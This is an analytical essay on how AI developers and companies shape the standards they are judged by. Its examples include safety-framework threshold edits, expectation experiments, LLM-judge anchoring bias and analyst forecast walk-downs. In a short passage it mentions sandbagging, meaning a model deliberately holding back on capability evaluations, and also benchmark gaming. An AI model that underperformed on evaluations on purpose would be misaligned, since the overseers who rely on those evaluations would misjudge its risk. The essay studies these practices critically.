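# How AI developers and AI systems can influence the standard they are judged by

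## What the bar is and how an evaluated party can move it

Bar-shaping is any action by an evaluated party that makes its own standard of success easier to meet. That standard, the bar, is whatever people compare a result with, such as a forecast, a rival's score, the performance of human experts, a safety limit, or a goal announced in advance. In AI, the evaluated party is usually a developer and sometimes the AI system itself. The evaluator may be a testing organisation, a regulator, an investor, a user, or the developer's own safety team. An action counts as bar-shaping whether the party eases the bar on purpose, by accident, or while doing something reasonable, such as truthfully reporting a bad quarter.

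In late February 2026, financial analysts expected C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, to report revenue of $77.7 million for the three months to the end of April, according to SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI shares plunge as earnings miss, shrinking sales and weak outlook* (2026). The company told them to expect $48 million to $52 million. In finance, such a forecast is called guidance, and the term applies equally well to what an AI developer says about a coming model. In May, C3 AI (2026) announced revenue of $51.6 million and headlined it "Within Guidance Range". Revenue was down 52.5% from a year earlier and was $26.1 million, or about a third, below the analysts' February estimate. By June, StockStory's *C3.ai (NYSE:AI) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q1 CY2026, Stock Jumps 11%* (2026) had reported the same revenue as 2.2% above the analysts' estimate, which had fallen to $50.5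 million.

In this case, the company could influence the expectation, and the expectation moved. Those two facts tell us very little about whether the company meant to make its result look better, though it is easy to treat all three as one question.

### The arithmetic

The outcome is the result minus the bar:

outcome = result − bar

When the bar is a forecast, this difference is the forecast error, and a positive error means the forecast was too low. The bar itself usually mixes two ingredients, since few evaluators either ignore what a party tells them or swallow it whole. A weighted average captures this:

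bar = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × guidance

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the evaluator gives to the guidance.

Suppose an evaluator expects a new model to score 70 on some test, the developer tells everyone to expect 60, and the evaluator weights the two predictions equally. The bar is then 65. If the model scores 68, it beats the bar by 3. If the developer had kept quiet, the bar would have stayed at 70 and the same score would have missed it by 2.

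| Developer's guidance | Bar (w = 0.5) | Outcome for a result of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | −2 |
| 68, an accurate forecast | 69 | −1 |
| 60 | 65 | +3 |

The 5-point swing equals w × (own estimate − guidance). A party's influence on the bar therefore depends on how far below the evaluator's estimate it is willing to set its guidance and on how much weight (w) the evaluator gives that guidance. At w = 0.2, the bar would be 68 and the model would only match it.

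In the middle row, accurate guidance also lowers the bar, but it brings the evaluator closer to the truth, from 2 points too high to 1. Guidance of 60 leaves the evaluator 3 points too low, which is further off than before the developer spoke. If the evaluator knows that this developer always guides 8 points low, they can add the 8 points back, and the low figure then helps the developer no more than an accurate one would.

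In C3 AI's case, analysts would have had to put a weight of about 0.98 on the midpoint of the company's guidance, $50 million, to lower their estimate from $77.7 million to $50.5 million. That weight overstates how much they deferred to the company. They learned the same day that revenue for the previous quarter was $53.3 million, when they had expected $75.91 million, and would surely have cut their estimates without any guidance. Still, the case shows how completely a new expectation can replace an old one. Companies rely on this in the "walk-down", in which they talk analysts down to a figure they can beat.

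### Four kinds of bar in AI

The formula fits best when the bar is a forecast. Users, investors and professional forecasters have expectations about how good the next model will be, and the developer, who has usually seen the model already, can raise or lower those expectations by what it says.

A developer can often choose a comparison baseline without persuading anybody. The baseline may be a competitor's model, the developer's own previous model, or people. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set itself the goal of finding holes in its safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between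 April and September. Anthropic therefore organised the contest that produced its human baseline, and a bounty that paid little or was badly advertised would have made that baseline easier to match. Anyone who recruits their own human baseline has the same opportunity, and having it is not evidence that Anthropic used it.

Capability thresholds rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. These often use stand-in tasks because testers don't want to test weapon-making directly. The score depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. For instance, testers might have the model reason step by step, or sample many answers and keep the best one. Developers report the results in a system card, a document of safety disclosures about the model. System cards can be long; Fortune (2026) put the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages.

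A developer's safety framework is a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, and it sets out how the developer will respond to evaluation results. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic calls it voluntary, but such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance institute GovAI. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

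In these tests, a low score is better for the developer. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its lighter safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. The sign in the formula therefore flips, and a higher threshold makes the bar easier. For example, a model that scores 68 crosses a threshold of 65 but not one of 70.

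Real thresholds are mostly written in words, so rewording can also raise them. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, so the clarified threshold is easier for the company to stay under. Anthropic said the edit left the substance of the policy much as it was, which may well be right, since readers had asked what the phrase meant.

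Frameworks also set standards for safeguards, and as with an ordinary bar, lowering one of these standards makes it easier to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic made one of its security standards easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from its scope, whatever the merits of the change.

The last kind of bar is a goal that a developer sets for itself. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", so it both sets the goals and grades itself on them. OpenAI has done the same with a goal for research automation. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI declared the goal achieved that month, according to its own metrics.

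Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's September definition of the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including jobs that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. About six months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken of delegating tasks that would take a person a few days, in an interview that the news site Hvylya relayed. The length of the tasks held steady. The earlier remark doesn't include "well-defined" or "under human direction", but both fairly describe what interns do. Still, "intern" is loose enough to fit several definitions, and a party that sets a loose goal keeps some freedom to pick the bar when it grades itself.

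### What to keep apart from bar-shaping

Gaming a benchmark is the easiest practice to distinguish from moving the bar. A developer that trains its model on leaked test questions raises the model's score but leaves the bar where it was. Both practices make the model look better to the evaluator than it should, but they need different remedies. Testing the model on new questions exposes an inflated score but doesn't correct an expectation that has been lowered.

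Honest caution is harder to tell apart, because a developer that really is unsure and a developer that is managing expectations may utter the same sentence. Sometimes the direction of the act settles it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, although Anthropic had not yet determined that the model needed them. That is caution, and it made the company's task harder. (The removal of insiders from the ASL-3 security standard came in the same month, so one launch can involve a cautious decision about the threshold and an easier standard for the safeguards.)

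A later decision is more ambiguous. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, based on the models it expected to build. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected rate of progress. The policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration. Declaring the threshold met early looks like caution to a safety evaluator, but the filing was an amendment to a prospectus, and investors may take the same declaration as good news about the product.

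Correcting a mistaken expectation can itself be bar-shaping. If the evaluator's estimate was too high, a correction lowers the bar, which counts as bar-shaping under a definition that ignores motive. Two checks help separate harmless corrections from the rest. The first is whether the correction moved the evaluator's estimate closer to the eventual result, as guidance of 68 does in the worked example and guidance of 60 does not. The second is whether the party would also have corrected an estimate that was too low. Over many releases, a developer that corrects only the expectations it is about to miss can keep its bar lower than a fully informed evaluator would set it, without saying anything false.

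### Hard cases

C3 AI's guidance was a truthful warning that also lowered expectations. It passes the accuracy check easily, since its midpoint was $1.6 million below the eventual revenue, while the analysts' earlier figure was $26.1 million above it. Investors still punished the company, whose shares fell more than 20% in late trading on the day it reported the weak quarter and gave the guidance. So C3 AI lowered its own bar, and it was right to do so. It is misleading, though, to later call the quarter a beat without saying which expectation it beat. The company's adjusted operating loss of $54.4 million was also smaller than even the favourable end of its guidance, a loss of $56 million, though the loss a year earlier had been only $31.2 million. C3 AI may have padded that range, or its cost-cutting may have gone faster than planned, which is roughly how its finance chief explained it,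 and one quarter's results aren't enough to tell which.

Revisions are harder to judge when a party changes a goal because it proved unwise. Anthropic's original policy required capability evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, disclosed the lapse, and lengthened the interval to six months on the grounds that a tight schedule leads to rushed elicitation. This is a good reason, since hurried testing tends to understate what a model can do, and a longer interval could therefore make the test more demanding. But the revision followed a missed deadline, and a three-day delay does not by itself justify three extra months. A fair way to judge any such revision is to ask whether the argument for it would have been just as strong if the party had met the original goal. Here it mostly would have been, though the argument supports some extension more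 clearly than it supports doubling the interval.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy is a harder case. The company dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did, arguing that a careful developer who pauses alone may let careless ones take the lead. It acknowledged in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was predicting that the old goal would prove unwise. Outsiders have to judge that prediction with less information than the company has, and the company benefits if they accept it.

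A model can also score low because its testers did a poor job. Suppose the threshold is 65 and a model capable of 68 scores only 60 on a weak test. The developer reports that the model is 5 points below the threshold when it is actually 3 points above. The threshold hasn't moved, so the error is in the result. This is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, only if the testers did a poor job on purpose or the model held back. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and picking the best of several answers. Nothing in the admission suggests that this was deliberate, and Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

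A bad measurement can still become a bar. If the 60 goes on record as the model's ability, forecasters will expect less of its successor. The developer can then present a successor that scores 68 as an 8-point advance, even though the underlying ability has not changed.

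## Whether lower expectations make an AI system look better

Lowering the bar helps a developer only if evaluators judge a result by how far it is above or below the bar. This is the assumption behind the formula outcome = result − bar, but people don't always judge that way. Someone who has heard that a model is mediocre may be pleasantly surprised by a decent answer, or may look for faults in it and find some.

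In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) describe two psychological theories of how expectations affect people's ratings of an AI system. Contrast theory holds that people respond to the gap between what they expected and what they got, so lowering their expectations should raise the ratings. Assimilation theory holds that people see roughly what they expected to see, so lowering their expectations should lower the ratings too.

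### An experiment in overselling and underselling

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether lower expectations make an AI system look better. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three GPT and three Claude, ranging from old and weak to fairly recent. They first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw a page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a stronger model (for example, GPT-5 before using GPT-3.5), and the rest saw one for a weaker model. Everyone then did three tasks with their model: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

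Participants rated the model before and after the tasks. The average ratings before use were:

| Landing page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The difference in ratings between oversold and undersold users is statistically significant on both scales. Most of the difference on intelligence came from underselling, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points relative to an accurate page, while overselling raised it by 0.13.

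After the tasks, users whose model had been undersold thought better of it than before, and users whose model had been oversold thought worse of it. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, so the oversold users still held the more favourable view. This is evidence against underselling a model to make it look better. The result is somewhat surprising because two thirds of the oversold users had the weakest models and two thirds of the undersold users had the strongest.

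I would put more weight on this result if the paper tested the remaining gap, which it doesn't.

The write-up also lists the first survey before the landing page. If that order were right, the page could not have affected the first ratings. It is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper treats those ratings as reactions to the page, and random assignment alone would rarely produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009).

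The landing page had no detectable effect on the quality of the submissions, as graded by GPT-5 (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.28). Each step up in the real ability of the model used raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006).

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what went along with a change in a user's impression of the model. They ran a separate regression for each candidate. The coefficients show how many standard deviations the impression rose for each standard deviation of the predictor:

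| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Of the six coefficients, all but the two for quality differ significantly from zero. Meeting expectations accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how impressions changed (the square of 0.47 or 0.50).

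The contrast with quality is probably a bit exaggerated. GPT-5's grades correlated with human raters' grades at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, and noisy grades can hide a real link. Users also reported their own expectations and impressions, so a good mood could have raised both.

### How disappointed users can still give higher ratings

At first sight these findings conflict. Oversold users gave higher ratings, as assimilation predicts, yet impressions followed whether the model met expectations, which sounds like contrast. The conflict disappears once we separate the final rating from the change in rating. Suppose that

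final rating = quality − k × (quality − expectation)

Here k is the pull towards the expectation minus the push away from it. If k is positive, assimilation wins, and if it is negative, contrast wins. Take a model of quality 68, and let each user's first impression equal what the developer told them to expect:

| Told to expect | Final rating if k = 0.25 | Change | Final rating if k = −0.25 | Change |
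|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | +6 | 70 | +10 |
| 76 | 70 | −6 | 66 | −10 |

In both cases, the undersold user's impression improves and the oversold user's gets worse. Only the final ratings show which effect is stronger. With k = 0.25, the oversold user is disappointed but still rates the system 4 points higher than the undersold user does.

The coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 describe changes, so they don't show that underselling a model leads to higher final ratings. Morabito and colleagues advise that an honestly marketed model is more likely to exceed expectations than one marketed at its benchmark ceiling. That is plausible, but a model that exceeds low expectations may still not get high ratings.

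### When low expectations do help

Khadpe and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot, but a human operator typed the replies. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, others on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. The operators didn't know which description a participant had read. After using the bot, participants who expected little rated it as more usable (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42).

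A follow-up with five descriptions suggests that low expectations help only when the bot greatly exceeds them. Willingness to keep using the flight-booking bot averaged 4.42 when it was described as a "toddler" and 3.35 when it was described as a "trained professional", but the descriptions in between brought no clear benefit over the professional. *An Exploration of the Relation Between Expectations and User Experience* offers a similar explanation, based on experiments in which people read a review of a simple online game and then played it. Their ratings moved towards the expectation set by the review when the game confirmed it and away from it when the game contradicted it.

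So k may be positive for small gaps and negative for large ones. This would reconcile the two AI experiments, although they also used different tasks and took place six years apart, and people in 2020 were used to much weaker chatbots. More recent evidence leans towards assimilation. In two experiments with 1,260 participants, *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) found that higher expectations led people to rate suggestions of equal quality more favourably.

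Even when low expectations lead users to rate a system more highly, they make people less interested in trying it. When Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 new people whether they would try the bot, interest averaged 1.5 out of 5 for the less competent descriptions and 2.95 for the more competent ones. A developer that needs users can't let interest drop much, which may be one reason why expectations are usually too high. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that vendors' claims and users' forecasts systematically overestimate the benefits of AI agents.

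Describing a system negatively may also fail to lower expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, told some participants that an AI system would worsen their performance at a letter-recognition task and increase their stress. These participants still expected to do better with it, and an online replication with 95 people found the same. Neither study actually used an AI system. In terms of the earlier formula for the bar, participants gave the guidance a weight, w, close to zero. The landing pages in the 2026 experiment may have worked better because they named familiar models and gave scores, which are harder to dismiss than a general warning.

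### Standards that rise without guidance

Expectations also change even when developers say nothing about their own models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two models. Visitors can vote for either answer, for a tie, or that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting.

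The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared each pair with itself over time, so the arrival of better models could not distort the trend. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

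The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy prompts in English, so harder prompts alone don't explain it. A change in who voted doesn't explain it either. Among voters active for at least a month, individuals became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Most of the drift was common to all the models. When Chen and colleagues estimated this shared drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

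The ranking, meanwhile, held steady. In 2024, when voters cast most of the votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00. To see why, imagine two answers worth 60 and 68. A voter who accepts anything above 65 picks the better answer, and a voter who demands 70 rejects both. The order of the answers is the same for both voters, and choosing between two answers on the screen doesn't require a remembered standard. (Stricter voters could still have changed the mix of contests that produced a winner, so the flat trend is a finding and doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone.)

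These votes were blind, so a developer could not have helped its model by playing it down. Voters' standard seems to have risen as models across the field improved. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes had gone from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer that plays down its own model will struggle to keep expectations low while its rivals' releases raise them.

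That last step is an inference, because the researchers had no record of which other AI systems the voters had used. The models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew over those months could have contributed. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws rather than more demanding. The data end in August 2024, so the pace since then is unknown.

### Which evaluations are exposed

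Users' expectations clearly affect how they rate an AI system, but a developer can't be sure whether lowering expectations will raise or lower the ratings. Modestly underselling a system will probably lower them.

Low guidance is more likely to work on investors. Analysts publish numerical forecasts, so everyone can see how a company's results compare, and stock markets tend to reward companies that beat the forecast. This now matters for Anthropic, which has listed its shares on the Nasdaq, according to TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026).

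Expectations can also affect press reactions, though it is hard to tell disappointment from a real defect. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered complaints about the model's real-world use a day after Google unveiled it with impressive scores. The scores may have raised hopes too far, or the model may have had weaknesses that the tests missed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to use. Feedback was mostly negative anyway, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The main complaint was that the model misjudges what users want, which lower expectations would not fix.

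Automated graders can also be biased, and low expectations tend to lower the grades they give. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random, failing score from an earlier round. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell the most, by 0.71 points, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points. Labels have less consistent effects. *The Silent Judge* found that two AI graders favoured answers marked as new over answers marked as old. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), revealing which model wrote each answer made AI graders only slightly less likely to favour their own.

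Expectations have much less effect on tests with fixed questions, objective scoring and a fixed pass mark. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI system was adapting word puzzles to them rated their own performance more highly, but their error rate did not change significantly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found the same pattern when it attached an "AI" label to a familiar system. A developer can still make such a test easier to pass by influencing the pass mark before it is set.

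## How companies bring analysts' forecasts down to a level they can beat

The best evidence on bar-shaping comes from the forecasts of stock-market analysts, most of whom work for brokerages. They forecast figures such as a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares) for the coming quarter and year. Data services combine these forecasts into an average or median, called the consensus. When journalists report that a company "beat" or "missed", they are comparing its results with the consensus. As C3 AI's case showed, the consensus can change a lot before the company reports its results.

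A company can guide analysts publicly, as C3 AI did when it published a revenue range, or privately, such as by phone. Before October 2000, much US guidance was private. Regulation Fair Disclosure then barred companies from giving important information to selected analysts before everyone else.

By then the walk-down was widely known. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1991 that many companies were encouraging analysts to set their forecasts artificially low. Business Week wrote in 1998 that quarterly estimates for large American companies tended to start 5% to 8% above the eventual earnings.

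### Five conditions for a walk-down

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) quotes both articles and sets out five conditions under which managers would want and be able to talk forecasts down.

1. Executives and companies sell shares soon after results. American law forbids insiders to trade on inside information, and by 1997 about 80% of companies had formal blackout periods, usually in the two months before results. Companies that issue new shares also tend to wait until just after results, when outsiders know the most about the business.

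2. Sellers care about the share price at that moment, since it determines how much money they raise. In 1994 the average American chief executive received stock options worth $1.2 million, almost as much as the $1.3 million in salary and bonus. A rule change in May 1991 also let executives exercise their options and sell the shares immediately, where previously they had to hold them for six months.

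3. Managers can influence analysts, who have reasons to cooperate. An analyst whose calls the company ignores will find it hard to do the job. Many analysts' employers also wanted investment banking work from the companies the analysts covered, and ten large brokerages paid $1.4 billion to settle allegations that this had compromised their research.

4. Early forecasts are too high. Analysts may want to please management, may choose to cover companies they already like, or may simply be optimists. The argument works with any of these explanations.

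5. The market rewards a company for beating the latest forecast, however it managed to do so.

The fifth condition is the least obvious. When a company talks its forecast down, it gives investors bad news, and its share price should fall. If beating the forecast later only recovers that loss, the company is no better off over the whole quarter, although the earlier fall may not hurt an executive who sells shares right after the results.

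### Forecasts from 1984 to 2001

Richardson and colleagues took American analysts' forecasts from 1984 to 2001 and calculated the median forecast for each company at successive points before its results. They then measured how wrong it was:

scaled forecast error = (actual earnings per share − forecast) ÷ share price

For example, suppose analysts forecast $1.15 a share, the company earns $1.20, and its shares cost $15.10 at the start of the period. The error is $0.05 ÷ $15.10, or 0.33% of the share price. Dividing by the price makes errors comparable across companies, since five cents matters more for a $15 share than for a $150 one.

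In every part of the period, the median forecast for annual earnings started too high and fell as the announcement approached. Until 1991 it did not fall below the eventual result. In 1992–94 it fell below the result about two months before the announcement, and from 1995 about three months before. The median final forecast was too low by only one cent a share. The pattern was similar among companies that existed throughout the period, so newly listed companies did not cause it.

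The change came when the incentives in the first two conditions were growing, as Richardson and colleagues predicted. The timing suggests a link, but many other things changed between the 1980s and the 1990s, and insider selling did not become more common. Insiders were net sellers after 67% of results in 1984–88 and 61% in 1998–2001, though the average value of what they sold rose from $0.46 million to $1.76 million.

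A comparison between companies gives a more direct test of the motive. Richardson and colleagues split 53,653 quarterly results according to whether the company's directors and officers were net sellers of its shares in the next 20 trading days:

| | No net insider selling | Net insider selling |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat the final forecast | 54% | 66% |
| Company met or beat the final forecast, given that the earliest forecast was too high | 21% | 27% |

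The bottom row measures the switch from optimism to pessimism within a quarter. In both rows, forecasts that were exactly right count as pessimistic, so the figures slightly overstate how often forecasts were too low.

After controls for company size, growth and profitability, companies with net insider selling were still about a fifth more likely to meet or beat the forecast, and about a fifth more likely to show the switch. Share sales by the company itself had a smaller effect. A company that issued new shares in the next quarter worth 10% of its market value was 3% more likely to meet or beat the forecast and 6% more likely to show the switch.

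Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that these quarterly effects are modest. Fewer than half of the quarters began with a forecast that was too high, and only about a quarter of those ended with one the company met or beat. These switches account for roughly 12% of all results, or about one in five of the results that met or beat the forecast. Most companies that beat a quarterly forecast therefore had no walk-down during the quarter. A full year leaves more room for a walk-down, because more than 70% of annual forecasts start too high.

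A harder problem is that executives may sell because good results have just raised the share price. In that case the beat causes the selling, without any planning. Richardson and colleagues reply that a switch from optimism to pessimism looks more like deliberate guidance than luck. But when the earliest forecast was too high, a "switch" only means that the company met or beat the final one. Executives who sell after any beat would therefore produce a gap like that between 21% and 27% without guiding anyone. The comparison shows that beats and insider sales go together, but not whether plans to sell led to the beats. The researchers could not observe managers' intentions, or most of what managers told analysts.

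### What a beat is worth

To test whether the market rewards companies for beating forecasts regardless of how they do it, researchers need to compare companies that performed equally well and differ only in how analysts' forecasts for them changed. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999) did this in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, using about 75,000 quarterly results from 1983 to 1997.

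Suppose that at the start of a quarter, analysts expect two companies to earn $1.00 a share each. During the quarter, they cut their forecast to $0.94 for the first company and $0.97 for the second. Both then earn $0.95, five cents less than analysts originally expected, but the first beats its final forecast by a cent while the second misses by two cents. Bartov and colleagues found that companies like the first returned almost 3% more over the quarter, on average, than companies like the second. These returns include any fall in the share price when analysts cut their forecasts.

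That figure comes from a working version of the study. In the published 2002 article, Bartov and colleagues report that the premium persisted but was somewhat smaller when the company had probably managed its earnings or the forecast.

Investors who pay this premium aren't necessarily being fooled. Companies that beat analysts' final forecasts also tended to do better afterwards, and Bartov and colleagues found no sign that the premium reversed over the next three years. The link with later performance was nearly as strong when the beat looked managed. Perhaps only reasonably healthy companies can arrange to beat their forecasts, in which case even an arranged beat is some evidence of a company's health.

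Missing a forecast can be expensive, especially for growth companies, whose share prices depend on hopes of rapid expansion. Skinner and Sloan (2002), in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, found that these companies were at least as likely to disappoint investors as to surprise them pleasantly, but that their shares fell disproportionately when they disappointed. If a miss lowers the share price more than an equally large beat raises it, managers have a good reason to get analysts to lower their forecasts by a cent or two. Other researchers have disputed that shares fall so heavily after a miss.

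The premium for beating forecasts is also disputed. Using what they describe as a more general method, Downing and Sharpe (2003) found that companies gained nothing in stock returns by getting bad news out early. In many cases, companies that seemed to be beating down expectations ended up worse off. This contradicts Bartov and colleagues and would mean that the fifth condition often fails. Managers might still talk forecasts down, because they only need to believe that beating them will pay.

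### AT&T's calls to analysts

Internal emails can sometimes show what a manager meant to do, which statistics can't. According to a complaint by the SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, the American telecoms company AT&T learned in March 2016 that its smartphone sales had fallen more steeply than expected. First-quarter revenue was going to fall short of analysts' estimates, which would be AT&T's third miss in a row.

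According to the law firm Debevoise, the chief financial officer then allegedly told the head of investor relations to "work the analysts" whose estimates of smartphone revenue were still too high, and the head of investor relations asked the team to "walk the analysts down". Over the six weeks before the results, three executives allegedly phoned analysts at about 20 firms in private and gave them AT&T's internal figures on smartphone sales and revenue. In some calls they allegedly passed off these figures as the public consensus, which the SEC took as evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules. AT&T's training materials listed both kinds of figure as information that matters to investors.

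The analysts cut their revenue forecasts substantially, and on April 26 AT&T reported revenue above the consensus.

The SEC sued in March 2021, accusing AT&T of breaking Regulation Fair Disclosure. AT&T asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial, but a federal judge refused about two months before the case was settled. The judge cited AT&T's policies, emails and training materials in concluding that the information was important enough for the regulation to apply. In December 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million, the largest penalty ever under the regulation, and the three executives agreed to pay $25,000 each. Neither the company nor the executives admitted or denied the allegations.

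If the allegations are true, AT&T was able to lower analysts' forecasts, did lower them, and intended to. It is unusual to have evidence on all three. The analysts apparently received real figures, which probably made their forecasts more accurate, so the calls may well pass the accuracy check that C3 AI's guidance passed. They do much worse on the other check, whether the company would also have corrected estimates that were too low, because the alleged instruction was to call the analysts whose numbers were too high.

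One case can't show how common the practice is. Most companies' emails never reach a court, and a regulator is more likely to sue when the evidence is unusually strong. The case is also about revenue, while most of the research is about earnings.

### Other reasons why forecasts fall

A company can also beat a forecast by adjusting its reported earnings. It has some discretion over accruals, the accounting entries that assign income and costs to particular periods, and can use them to report an extra cent per share. Like gaming a benchmark, this improves the result without changing the standard. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't tell the two methods apart in their data.

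McVay, Nagar and Tang (2006), in *Trading incentives to meet the analyst forecast*, tried to separate the use of accruals from downward guidance to analysts. They looked at 21,952 quarterly results from the 1990s that just met the forecast (by zero or one cent) or just missed it (by one or two). Managers sold about 56% more of their shares after just meeting the forecast than after just missing it. Companies that just met the forecast had also guided analysts downward more than those that just missed, but they had not guided them down further when managers went on to sell shares. However, the more shares managers sold, the more likely it was that the company had used accruals to reach the forecast.

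This result weakens the link between guidance and personal profit, which is central to Richardson and colleagues' account. McVay and colleagues still found that companies guide forecasts down. Managers may do this for other reasons, such as keeping their jobs or avoiding lawsuits, and turn to accruals when they have shares to sell. The study also supports the view that some of the behaviour is deliberate. It found no such link between accruals and share sales by large shareholders and other insiders who don't run the company, although a jump in the share price should tempt them just as much.

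Forecasts may also start too high because earnings are hard to predict. In *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives*, Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016) argue that analysts' incentives inflate forecasts more when earnings are harder to predict. An analyst who wants to please a company's managers can defend a forecast of $1.40 a share if earnings might plausibly fall anywhere from $0.50 to $1.50, but not if the plausible range is $0.95 to $1.05. On this account, difficulty and incentives together produce the walk-down, so evidence that difficulty plays a part isn't evidence that incentives don't.

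A later study, *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs* (Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng, 2023), found a walk-down among forecasters who have little reason to please anyone. It examined forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2015, made by professional economists in a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that keeps individual forecasts anonymous. Their average forecast for a given quarter also started too high and came down as the quarter approached. So did the internal forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its interest-rate decisions, and those economists have no obvious reason to help the government beat a growth target.

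Patatoukas and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that economies tend to contract suddenly and recover gradually, so forecasters miss downturns by more than they miss upturns. Suppose growth is 3% in nine quarters out of ten and −3% in the tenth, and forecasters predict 3% each time until a downturn becomes visible. Their early forecasts will be too high by 0.6 points on average, and their average forecast will fall as they recognise the bad quarters, even if nobody deliberately skews a forecast.

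The same process seems to affect company earnings. Revisions to growth forecasts account for nearly half of the variation over time in revisions to total earnings forecasts. The earnings walk-down is also almost twice as large in industries that depend on the business cycle, such as consumer luxuries, as in steadier ones, such as household staples.

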